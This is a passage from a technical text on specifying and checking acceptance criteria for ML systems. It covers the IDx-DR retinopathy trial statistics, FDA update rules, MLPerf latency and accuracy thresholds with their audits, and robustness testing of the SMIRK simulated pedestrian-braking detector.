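After the practice's own staff finished, a certified photographer took more pictures of each patient's eyes with a different camera. These included stereo photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a scan that measures its thickness. The pictures went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which grades eye images for clinical trials. Three of its readers graded the photographs on a standard severity scale without knowing the software's answer, and the majority decided the grade. If each reader is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

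A single doctor would have been a much weaker oracle. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into patients' eyes caught 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by the same scale. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the doctor finds 66 of them. A model that missed the same 134 patients as the doctor would get a perfect score. A perfect model would flag all 200, but 134 of those correct answers would count as false alarms, so its specificity would appear to be 86%.

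The stricter reference probably made IDx-DR look worse than it had in the laboratory, where a nearly identical version had a sensitivity of 97%. The laboratory readers judged the same flat pictures as the software, so they could not see swelling that shows only in stereo. The laboratory pictures were probably also better than those that beginners took in the trial. The choice of grading scale can also change the result. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, cites a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one scale and 68% under another.

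The reading centre made mistakes too. From the photographs, its readers found only 6 of the 19 cases of swelling at the centre of the retina that the thickness scans showed. The trial's main analysis used only the photographs as its reference. Adding the scans lowered the software's sensitivity slightly, to 85.9%.

### What "met the endpoint" means

Of the 900 participants, 819 had both a result from the software and a grade from the reading centre. The software correctly identified 173 of the 198 participants with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The published figures differ slightly because they come from a statistical model, which also corrects specificity for the extra recruitment of high-risk patients.

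| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Threshold | Null value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Patients with readable images | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% | 80% | None given |

The 80% comes from the company's plan for testing whether beginners could use the camera.

The interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is at least 85%. The trial succeeded because the statistical test used the null values in the last column, which are the levels of poor performance that the data have to rule out. Success required ruling out both null values, each with at most a 2.5% risk of error. The 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, the performance that the researchers assumed when they calculated how many patients they needed. "Met the endpoint"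 therefore means that the measured sensitivity was above 85% and the true sensitivity is very probably above 75%.

Catching 161 of the 198 diseased patients (81%) would have been enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75%. A system with a true sensitivity of 80% would have more than a one-in-three chance of catching at least that many. IDx-DR caught 173, but it would have needed to catch 179 to bring the lower end of the confidence interval above 85%. The distinction makes no difference for specificity, because the whole interval is above 82.5%.

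Innolitics lists stricter acceptance criteria for a later device of the same kind. The lower end of the confidence interval had to be at least 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. The device met both criteria with one picture per eye but missed the specificity criterion with two. IDx-DR's 2018 result would have met the specificity criterion but missed the sensitivity criterion by 0.2 percentage points.

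IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was in danger. It missed 25 patients with disease, and 24 of them had the lowest grade that counted as disease. Because severe disease was easier to detect, recruiting high-risk patients may have raised the measured sensitivity, and the researchers planned no correction for this.

### Results for 1,000 patients

About 24% of the 819 patients had the disease. The rate was 19% among the 500 recruited before the trial switched to high-risk patients, and a clinic that screens the same people every year should find fewer new cases. The table applies the published sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients with readable images, assuming that 20% or 5% of them have the disease.

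| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 174 | 44 |
| Cases missed | 26 | 6 |
| False alarms | 74 | 88 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 70% | 33% |
| Share of cleared patients who do not | 97% | 99% |

At the lower rate, two out of three referrals are unnecessary, which matters where specialists are scarce. The number of missed cases is also uncertain. At the 20% rate, the interval for sensitivity corresponds to 18 to 36 missed cases, and a system with a sensitivity of 75%, the null value, would miss 50.

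IDx-DR should be compared with what happens without it. If half of the 200 patients with the disease saw an ophthalmologist who caught 73% of cases, the best of the three figures above, doctors would find 73 of the 200. Screening everyone with IDx-DR would flag 174, but those patients would still have to see a specialist. In *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Galindez, Wang and colleagues followed 225 mostly African American patients in New Orleans and found the system reliable, but 29.8% of those with a positive result did not attend their eye appointment. At that rate, about 122 of the 174 would reach a specialist.

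That may still be an improvement. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, includes a US study in which 35.5% of patients screened with IDx-DR had a follow-up within three months, compared with 12% of a control group. The patients were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Patients and cameras outside the trial

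The main analysis left out 33 patients whose images the software could not read, ten of whom had the disease. (The FDA's summary gives the number left out as 38 in one place and 33 in another.) If those ten count as missed, sensitivity drops to 83%. But the product's instructions are for doctors to retest or refer anyone without a result, and counting all 33 as positive gives a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. An accuracy requirement therefore has to state how to count patients without a result.

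Another 40 patients had no grade from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about every one of them. Sensitivity was then 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. The whole interval is still above 75%, but it is also below 85%.

Black participants were about twice as likely as others to be left out of the analysis because of unreadable pictures or missing grades (34 of 265, compared with 39 of 627). Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race across all groups. Comparing Black participants with everyone else gives a p-value below 0.01, though a low p-value is less convincing when the comparison is chosen after seeing the data. The published table doesn't separate unreadable pictures from missing grades, so the cause is unclear.

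The trial also excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or earlier laser treatment of the retina, and only 12 of the 819 patients were Asian, so it offers little evidence about these groups. A negative result also does not mean that the eyes are healthy. The software was not designed to detect glaucoma, and it did not flag 6 of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of that disease. All the pictures the software analysed came from one camera model, the Topcon NW400, and Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore* page still limits the product to that model.

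### Performance in ordinary clinics

A German study shows how much the imaging procedure contributed to the trial's results. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested 875 patients at a diabetes hospital. They did not allow pupil-dilating eye drops or new pictures after the software rejected a set. Staff could not get pictures of 10.5% of the patients, and the software could not analyse those of another 26.1%. In the US trial, about 24% of patients needed drops before the software could give an answer, so a high failure rate without them is unsurprising.

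Practice with the camera also affected how many picture sets the software rejected. On a medical student's first day, it rejected 46.9% of them. By the fourth day it rejected none, but after a break of more than six months it rejected 18.8%.

Among the patients who got a result, the software rated the disease as more severe than the ophthalmologist did in 41.0% of cases and less severe in 4.8%. These figures are not comparable with the trial's specificity because the European version gives four grades, and rating a healthy eye as mildly diseased counts as an overestimate even though it would not lead to a referral in the US version. Each patient's result was also compared with the opinion of only one ophthalmologist, so some of the overestimates may be disease that the doctor missed. Hunfeld and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a physician should continue to supervise the system.

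Other screening systems have given mixed results. At a Belgian hospital clinic, Berrada and Crenier measured a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 98.7%, but their main analysis covered only 353 of the 405 patients screened. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (June 2026) found many false positives but could not conclude whether the performance was good enough because, to its authors' knowledge, neither sensitivity nor specificity has a universally accepted threshold. The thresholds IDx negotiated with the FDA have not become a general standard.

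### Updating a cleared model

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it required a protocol stating which changes could have that effect.

The company has since used different kinds of evidence for new versions. For an update in 2021, it stated that the changes did not affect clinical performance and, according to Innolitics, referred back to the original trial. For version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in 2022, it ran the new software on data from that trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* entry gives a sensitivity of 87.7% (interval 82.2% to 92.0%) and a specificity of 90.1%. Reusing the trial data is cheap and allows a direct comparison with the old version, but the data were by then several years old. The entry does not describe the development data,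 so outsiders cannot tell whether the developers had already used the trial's images to improve the software.

*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another trial, which the company ran with new patients at eight primary-care practices in 2023. The trial tested a version of the software that works with a handheld camera and one picture per eye. The handheld camera covers less of the retina than the Topcon camera and produces pictures with less contrast, so results from the Topcon camera would not have shown whether the software still worked.

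Clearance took 181 days for the 2021 IDx-DR update (510k Database) and 269 days for the 2022 update (510k Database). Since December 2022, US law has offered a faster route, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission. Neither IDx-DR update had such a plan.

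The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned change, such as retraining on new data or adding a camera model
- a protocol for making and testing the changes, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The guidance, which the FDA reissued in August 2025, is not legally binding. The 2024 text recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, for instance to release an update that fails the criteria, it will probably need a new submission.

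For IDx-DR, a plan could have named a second camera, a number of new patients and a minimum for the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity. The FDA would have judged those choices beforehand, but the company would then have run the test and applied the criteria itself, and the agency would not have reviewed the result before release. The wording of the criteria, including whether the score itself or the lower end of its interval must reach the minimum, therefore matters more than it did in 2018.

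The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, which covers their whole life cycle, has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing it a priority for fiscal year 2027.

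## Response-time limits in the MLPerf inference benchmark

The IDx-DR trial set thresholds for accuracy and readable images but not for speed, because a patient in a clinic can wait a few seconds for a result. A driver-assistance system needs results faster than that. MLPerf Inference is the computer industry's standard test of how fast systems perform inference, which means running a trained model. MLCommons, a non-profit industry group, publishes the rules and the results. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies enter their own systems and run the tests themselves.

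### Why a model has no runtime of its own

A model's accuracy stays roughly the same on any computer that runs it faithfully, but its response time depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests that arrive at once. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the test, reports a roughly 10,000-fold difference in performance between the smallest and largest systems in the first round. A tester also cannot work out a model's speed from its size. One object detector needed 175 times as many operations per image as another, but its throughput was only 50 to 60 times lower.

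Load has just as large an effect. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, from MLPerf Endpoints, a newer MLCommons test. The unit is the token, a word or piece of a word that a language model produces in one step.

| Requests in progress | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user | Wait for the first token (90th percentile) |
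|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

Under the heavier load, the rack does about 61 times as much work, but users wait 47 times as long for an answer to begin. AI chips are most efficient when they process many requests in a batch, which makes each request take longer.

Requests also queue when the server is busy. In the simplest mathematical model, requests arrive at random and the server handles them one at a time. If *a* requests arrive per second and the server can handle *c*, the average response time is 1/(*c* − *a*) seconds. With a capacity of 100 requests per second, the average is 20 milliseconds when 50 arrive per second, 100 milliseconds when 90 arrive and one second when 99 arrive. Response times measured at half load are therefore a poor guide to response times in the busiest hour.

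### Latency, throughput, memory and energy

Latency is the time one request takes, and throughput is the number of requests or tokens the system completes per second. Memory matters mostly because the model has to fit in it. GPT-OSS 120B, an open language model that MLCommons (2026) added to the benchmark in version 6.0, has 117 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 117 GB, over 200 times the memory of the phones that the botanical garden lends out.

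*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's new rack delivers over ten times the throughput per watt of the previous generation when running AI agents. A buyer cannot infer response time from that ratio, because large batches can raise throughput per watt while making each user wait longer.

For latency, the choice of statistic can reverse a verdict. Suppose a requirement sets a limit of 200 milliseconds, and a tester sends ten requests to each of two systems:

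| System | Response times in milliseconds | Average | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 85, 95, 80, 690, 90, 100, 85, 95, 90 | 150 | 690 |
| B | 165, 170, 160, 175, 185, 170, 155, 180, 175, 165 | 170 | 185 |

System A has the better average, but one of its answers took more than three times the limit. If 90% of requests must meet the limit, A passes, because nine of its ten answers did. If 99% must meet it, A fails and B passes, though ten requests are far too few to confirm either result.

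### The load generator

Every MLPerf entrant uses the same load generator, a program that sends requests to the system being tested and records when the answers come back. Entrants may not modify it, according to *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020), which describes the benchmark's version for phones. They supply the whole system being tested, including the chips and the software that runs the model, and the load generator treats it as a black box. The load generator has an accuracy mode, which sends the whole dataset so that a script can score the answers, and a performance mode, which sends a random selection and measures the time.

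Requests reach a phone in a different pattern from a website, so the benchmark has several scenarios. Reddi and colleagues describe the original four:

| Scenario | How requests arrive | Reported result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | Each one after the previous answer | 90th-percentile latency | Autocomplete |
| Multistream | Several inputs together, at fixed intervals | Number of inputs handled together within the limit | Driver assistance with several cameras |
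| Server | Singly, at random moments | Requests per second within the limit | Translation website |
| Offline | All at once | Inputs per second, with no latency limit | Sorting a photo collection |

In the first server tests, the response-time limit was 15 milliseconds for the larger image classifier and 250 milliseconds for translation. At most 1% of image requests and 3% of translation requests could exceed it. The organisers consulted members and based the limits partly on what systems could already do.

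Latency limits can reduce throughput substantially. Reddi and colleagues compared the server and offline results of 11 systems. Those that ran the translation model lost 39% to 55% of their throughput under the limit, while those that ran the larger image classifier lost 3% to 35%. Because the loss varies with both the model and the system, a buyer can't estimate server throughput by reducing every offline figure by the same percentage.

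Language models now also have an interactive scenario with tighter response-time limits. For version 6.0, NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, at 2.49 million tokens per second offline, 1.56 million in the server scenario and 0.25 million in the interactive one. These figures come from several entries, possibly on systems of different sizes. In the same list, GPT-OSS 120B is slightly faster in the server scenario than offline, which would be odd on a single system.

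### Accuracy floors

An entrant could also make a model faster by making it less accurate. The usual technique is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. This speeds up the arithmetic, but rounding errors can change some answers. The benchmark's closed division, in which all entrants must run an equivalent of the same reference model, therefore sets a minimum score, typically 99% or 99.9% of the reference model's. The reference image classifier got 76.46% of the images right, so an entrant's version had to get at least 75.70% right.

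This floor resembles the non-inferiority margin for blurred flowers, without the allowance for chance. Like that margin, it limits only the loss, and the reference classifier was itself wrong on nearly one image in four. Reddi and colleagues consider it sensible to give up 1% of accuracy for half the cost when identifying cat photos, but risky when detecting pedestrians. (Government tests of face recognition do the reverse, measuring accuracy under a time limit.)

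Commercial services that rent out models have no such floor. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) used test questions to compare 103 of these services with the firm's own copies of the same models. Twenty-four services scored lower than the copies by more than chance would explain. According to the firm, providers trade accuracy for speed and lower cost by quantizing models and capping the length of answers, and some losses are due to bugs.

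### Time to first token and time per output token

Most chat services display an answer while the model is still producing it. Users notice how long they wait for it to begin and how fast it then continues. Time to first token, according to the IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, runs from the start of the request to the arrival of the first token. Time per output token is the average gap after that:

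(total response time − time to first token) / (number of tokens − 1)

The server test for Llama 2 70B, an older open model from Meta, allows 2 seconds to the first token and 200 milliseconds per token after that, according to the version 5.1 table in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. For the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, the limits are 6 seconds and 175 milliseconds. For each model, 99% of requests must meet both limits.

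These limits suit a person who reads the answer as it appears. At 200 milliseconds per token, the text appears at about 225 words a minute, assuming three words for every four tokens. The reference answers for Llama 2 70B average 294 tokens, and an answer of that length can take just over a minute and still meet both limits. That would be much too slow for a program that needs the whole answer before it can act.

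Time per output token is an average, so it can also hide a long pause. Suppose a 294-token answer stops for 20 seconds in the middle, and every other gap between tokens is 50 milliseconds. The average gap is 118 milliseconds, well within the limit, but many users would assume the service had crashed.

### How many queries a tail-latency claim needs

To claim that 99 in 100 requests meet a limit, a tester must estimate the share of slow requests precisely. Reddi and colleagues calculate the number of queries *N* in the same way as the sample size of an opinion poll:

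*N* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the share of requests that must meet the limit and *m* is the margin of error. For 99% confidence, *z* is 2.576. The MLPerf team set the margin at one-twentieth of the share that may be late, so *m* = (1 − *p*)/20.

| Share that must meet the limit | Margin, in percentage points | Queries needed | Slow queries among them, if the system is exactly at the limit |
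|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 23,886 | 2,389 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 50,425 | 2,521 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 262,742 | 2,627 |

The number of queries grows because the tester needs roughly 2,500 slow ones in every case (last column), and slow queries become rarer as the requirement gets stricter. Substituting the margin into the formula gives about 2,654 × *p*/(1 − *p*), which rises to 2.65 million queries for 99.9%. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025) nevertheless sets 99.9% for safety-critical driving tasks, because drivers need a response within milliseconds in an emergency. That figure is a compromise that lets entrants finish in about a day instead of weeks.

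Most tests with latency limits now finish in around ten minutes. MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* attribute this to early stopping, which lets a system comfortably within its limit pass with far fewer queries than a system close to its limit. For example, if 459 independent queries all meet the limit, a tester can be 99% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are late.

### From requirement to verdict for Llama 2 70B

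Llama 2 70B was still among the tests in version 6.1, whose results MLCommons published in September 2026. The server test is meant to reflect the need to answer as many users as possible without making them wait too long or giving them worse answers. The benchmark sets six thresholds for this. The results below are for an invented entrant whose system receives 50 requests per second.

| Measure | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
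|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 99th percentile | At most 2,000 ms | 1,400 ms | Pass |
| Time per output token, 99th percentile | At most 200 ms | 120 ms | Pass |
| ROUGE-1 | At least 43.99 | 44.10 | Pass |
| ROUGE-2 | At least 21.81 | 21.90 | Pass |
| ROUGE-L | At least 28.33 | 28.40 | Pass |
| Average length of an answer | More than 265 tokens | 290 tokens | Pass |

The test data are 24,576 prompts from the public OpenOrca collection, whose stored answers serve as the oracle. ROUGE scores measure how much the wording of two texts overlaps. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. These scores are useful for checking whether a sped-up model still performs like the original, but they would be a poor test of truth, since "the payment is due" and "the payment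 is not due" overlap almost completely. The length threshold stops an entrant from saving time by cutting answers short.

The entrant then tries 60 requests per second, but the 99th percentile of time to first token rises to 2,600 milliseconds, so the run fails. If no rate between 50 and 60 passes, the entrant reports 50 requests per second, or about 14,500 tokens per second. It can enter this result only under the 99% accuracy floor, because its ROUGE-1 score is below the 44.39 required for the 99.9% floor.

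### Entrants run the tests and other people check them

As in MLTE, the people who built the system run the tests, but MLPerf entrants must use the organisers' data, thresholds and load generator. They upload their code, a description of the system and the load generator's logs to a shared repository, where reviewers check them before publication.

The main argument for self-testing is that entrants already have the machines and the experts to run them. An independent laboratory would have to buy or borrow each machine, including models not yet on sale, and learn to run it well. Some of these systems are large. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), AMD entered a cluster of 512 chips and NVIDIA one of 288. Entrants' competitors also have good reason to look for mistakes in the results.

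In the first round, reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results, and the organisers published 166 of those results. Some entries missed the accuracy or latency limits or ran too few queries, and some entrants had misread the rules. Automatic checks caught many of these problems, so only about three engineers had to go through the entries by hand.

Reviewers often cannot inspect an entrant's proprietary software, so some of the audits are black-box tests. The rules ban caching, or reusing a stored answer when a query is repeated. To detect it, an auditor sends one set of queries with repeats and another without. If the set with repeats runs much faster, the system is probably caching. Another audit changes the random seed that determines the order of the queries, in case the entrant has tuned the system to the official order. A third compares a sample of the answers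 from the timed run with those from the accuracy run, because a system could otherwise give accurate answers only in the accuracy run.

These audits do not stop entrants from tuning their systems to the benchmark. The datasets are public, and entrants know the exact model and limits months ahead. The rules forbid optimisations that would not work in production, but they allow entrants to adjust software for one model. HardverFokusz.hu reports that NVIDIA improved performance up to 1.6-fold through software alone between versions 6.0 and 6.1, which came out five and a half months apart. Customers benefit if they receive the same software and use the same model. Otherwise, as Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) points out, they will run stock settings unless someone tunes the system for them.

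Entrants also choose which tests to enter. *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, by taekim, reports that in the April 2026 round AMD had no result for DeepSeek-R1 and Google did not enter its current chip. By September, AMD led the DeepSeek-R1 test with its 512 chips, but winning with the largest cluster is weak evidence about the chip. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* criticises the companies for presenting results from different configurations, models and scenarios, chosen to flatter their own products.

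### What a mission owner still has to specify

MLPerf results can help buyers draw up a shortlist, as long as they compare systems of similar size on the same model and scenario. Each result also has a label showing whether the system is already on sale. But the benchmark does not include the particular device, network and workload of the mission owner, who will use the model's output and be responsible for the outcome.

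The measured response time also depends on where the tester measures it. The IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026) describes a request that passes through a gateway, a security filter and a load balancer before it reaches the model. A user waits for all of these steps, but a measurement taken at the model leaves out most of the delay. MLPerf Inference also doesn't time some of the input preparation. Version 6.1 comes closer to ordinary use with a test that times a whole chain of models, from searching a document collection to writing the answer.

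MLPerf Endpoints publishes performance at many levels of load. MLCommons explains that "latency always explodes as utilization peaks", so a single score cannot serve every customer. A mission owner who expects 40 simultaneous users can look up the result for about that number, but still has to estimate the number of users correctly.

The voice-recognition requirement from the MLTE example, "at most 5 seconds", could then become:

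- **Device and network:** the analysts' own computers, connected over the office network, with the clock running from the click to the displayed answer
- **Load:** 40 analysts working at once, with recordings of up to ten minutes
- **Usual limit:** 5 seconds for at least 99 in 100 recordings
- **Worst acceptable delay:** 20 seconds, with a failed request counted as late

The last line is necessary because a 99% limit does not restrict how long the remaining 1% of responses can take. If each of the 40 analysts submits 50 recordings a day, 20 of those 2,000 recordings could take any length of time without breaking the limit. The problem grows when one task needs several answers from the model. If a task needs 20 answers in a row and each has a 1% chance of being late, about 18% of tasks will have at least one late answer.

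The mission owner's staff can run this test themselves, since they need only a clock to judge the results. By the earlier calculation, 299 recordings without a late answer would be enough if the delays were independent, but slow answers tend to cluster when the system is busy. Staff should therefore use well over 299 recordings and spread them over several working days, including the busiest hours.

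## Robustness of pedestrian and obstacle detection

The pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system must be fast, and it must also work in bad weather. A robustness requirement has to specify the change in the inputs (such as fog), its strength (visibility down to 50 metres), the measure (the share of pedestrians detected) and either the largest drop in that measure or the lowest score that still passes. The flower app's blur requirement did not specify an acceptable drop.

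The changes made to test images should be ones that occur in use. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, argue that for a driverless car, robustness to weather is more meaningful than robustness to image contrast. Lowering a picture's contrast is a simple substitute for fog, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

### Natural variation and deliberate attack

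Fog, dirt on the lens and unusual clothing are natural variations, so a tester can sample them and report how often the detector fails. In a deliberate attack, someone searches for inputs that make the detector fail. A detector that fails on one natural variation in 10,000 may be good enough for a car, but an attacker who finds that variation can use it every time. A failure rate under random changes is therefore weak evidence about security, and testers who care about attacks have to search for the worst case.

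SoS-VO's *Autonomous Vehicles Can Be Fooled to 'See' Nonexistent Obstacles* reports that University of Michigan researchers made Baidu's Apollo, a widely used driving system, detect a nonexistent obstacle by sending false signals to its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. ISO 21448, the main car-safety standard for hazards of this kind, covers foreseeable misuse but excludes attacks, so a car can meet the standard and still be easy to fool.

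### From a braking hazard to limits on a detector

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that Swedish companies and researchers built for a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) publishes the system's code, data and whole safety argument. The detector is now several years old, but outsiders can check every step from the hazard to the test result.

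When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, the YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second model, part of the safety cage, compares the image with the training data. The safety cage prevents SMIRK from braking if the difference is too large.

The team identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), the result can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team's limits fit this difference because they allow far more misses than false alarms. The specific numbers have weaker support, because the 93% minimum for detections comes from an example in a safety guide, and the team then confirmed that SMIRK could reach it.

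The operating conditions are narrow: a single-lane country road on a clear day, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Within them, the detector had to meet these four limits, among others:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
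| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as judged | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position and process at least 10 images per second. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, a rate of about 19 images per second.

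The results come from 208,884 images that the developers had not used. Engineers from Infotiv, which did not help develop the model, led the testing. But Infotiv belonged to the project and its staff co-wrote the paper, so it had something to gain from a pass and was not fully independent.

The simulator served as the oracle because it stores the exact position of each figure. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least half of their combined area. This rule counts a badly placed box around a real pedestrian as a false alarm, although braking would be the right response.

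### Two limits that SMIRK missed

Without the safety cage, the detector exceeded the false-alarm limit. The developers had adjusted its confidence cut-off to meet the limit on their own images, where the only non-pedestrian object was a cylinder. The false-alarm rate rose to 0.42% when they tried cones and spheres, and it was 0.21% when Infotiv tried cubes and pyramids. The safety cage rejected all these shapes and brought the rate back under the limit.

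Even the 0.42% figure understates the problem, because about 97% of the images contained a pedestrian. In the developers' test, the detector raised about 430 false alarms on cones and spheres in roughly 4,100 images without a pedestrian, or more than one for every ten such images. On a country road, nearly every image has no pedestrian. A limit on false alarms per pedestrian-free image, or per hour of driving, would have matched the ghost-braking hazard better.

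The requirement limits runs of missed images because consecutive misses do more harm than scattered ones. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 2 metres between images, so one miss delays detection only slightly, but five in a row delay it by almost 10 metres. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image runs. SMIRK with its safety cage missed two or more images in 2.3% of runs, so it fails that requirement. Borg and colleagues counted the result as a pass because they used a limit of 3%, without explaining the change.

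### The construction worker

The human figures in Infotiv's images were a woman in business clothes, a male construction worker and a child. The table gives the share of pedestrian images, at all distances, in which SMIRK missed the person.

| Group | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
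| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| At the edge of the picture | 16.0% | 21.9% |

Borg and colleagues describe the child as the most difficult case but show that SMIRK still meets its limits for children. Most of the cases where SMIRK missed the child occurred at more than 80 metres, outside the operating conditions. Within 80 metres, it missed the child in only 0.6% of images.

The construction worker is the more serious case, though the paper does not discuss it. Its tables imply that he accounts for about 2,590 of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres. Since each figure went through the same scenarios, about 29,000 images show him within that distance, and SMIRK missed him in about 9% of them (8% by the paper's way of counting), which is above the 7% limit. The detector almost always found him, but the safety cage then rejected those detections, probably because the three figures in its training data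 wore casual or business clothes.

SMIRK was required to detect pedestrians whatever their appearance, but the requirement set no threshold, so no result could clearly fail it. The subgroups are also less varied than their image counts suggest. All 67,600 images of the worker show the same digital man in different positions, so testing on them cannot establish how well SMIRK would detect another worker in another jacket.

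Clothing also affects pedestrian detection in real cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, as Automotive Dive reports. The cars approached a crossing dummy at 25 mph in the dark or under weak crosswalk lighting. According to Zino, in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, and neither slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips, which help human drivers see people at night. The Subaru avoided the dummy in all but one run, so the failure was not inevitable with the technology of the time.

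### What the simulated crashes add

A car can still hit someone even if its detector passes tests on single images, so the team also tested the complete braking system. They described each scene by six properties: the pedestrian's appearance, starting side, distance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. The chosen values give 2,430 combinations. To save time, the team ran 25 scenarios selected by pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values at least once.

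Twenty-five runs are too few for that aim, because pairing each of the six appearances with each of the five walking directions takes at least 30. The pedestrian moved straight towards the car in only one scenario. She started 20 metres away from the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit her at 15.99. Perhaps braking could not have prevented the impact, but about a second of hard braking should have reduced the speed much more, and the paper does not explain why it did not. In another scenario, the car slowed from 11 metres per second to 3.1 before hitting the pedestrian.

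Both collisions counted as passes because the only requirement was that SMIRK start to brake. It started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios, and it never braked in the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes. The results held when the team repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% to every numerical value in them.

The simulator's simplicity limits how far these passes apply to real roads. Apart from drifting clouds, scenes contained only what the team put there, so SMIRK was never tested with road signs, dogs or shadows. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared one simple signature. The evidence on ghost braking is therefore the weakest. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

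### Dividing up the operating conditions

Testers cannot try every possible street scene, so they divide the scenes into groups and test a few from each, a technique called equivalence partitioning. A related technique, boundary value analysis, places tests on either side of a limit, for example with pedestrians at 79 and 81 metres. Elvira (2025) applied both techniques to industrial and academic object detectors in a series of case studies and found that they revealed behaviour that ordinary scores such as accuracy do not capture.

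It is hard to decide how fine the groups should be. Engineers who test conventional brakes use the uniformity hypothesis, assuming that the result does not depend on which value they pick from a group. If one group covers speeds from 30 to 80 km/h, a test at 35 should give the same result as a test at 72. A learned model can't satisfy this assumption, because it will get some scenes wrong and nearly identical ones right.

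Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, therefore change the hypothesis to be that every test in a group should have the same probability of failing. If some members of a group fail more often than others, the tester has to split the group. For example, with the safety cage on, SMIRK missed a man in business-casual clothes in 0.16% of images and the construction worker in 3.8%, so "adult man" is too broad a group.

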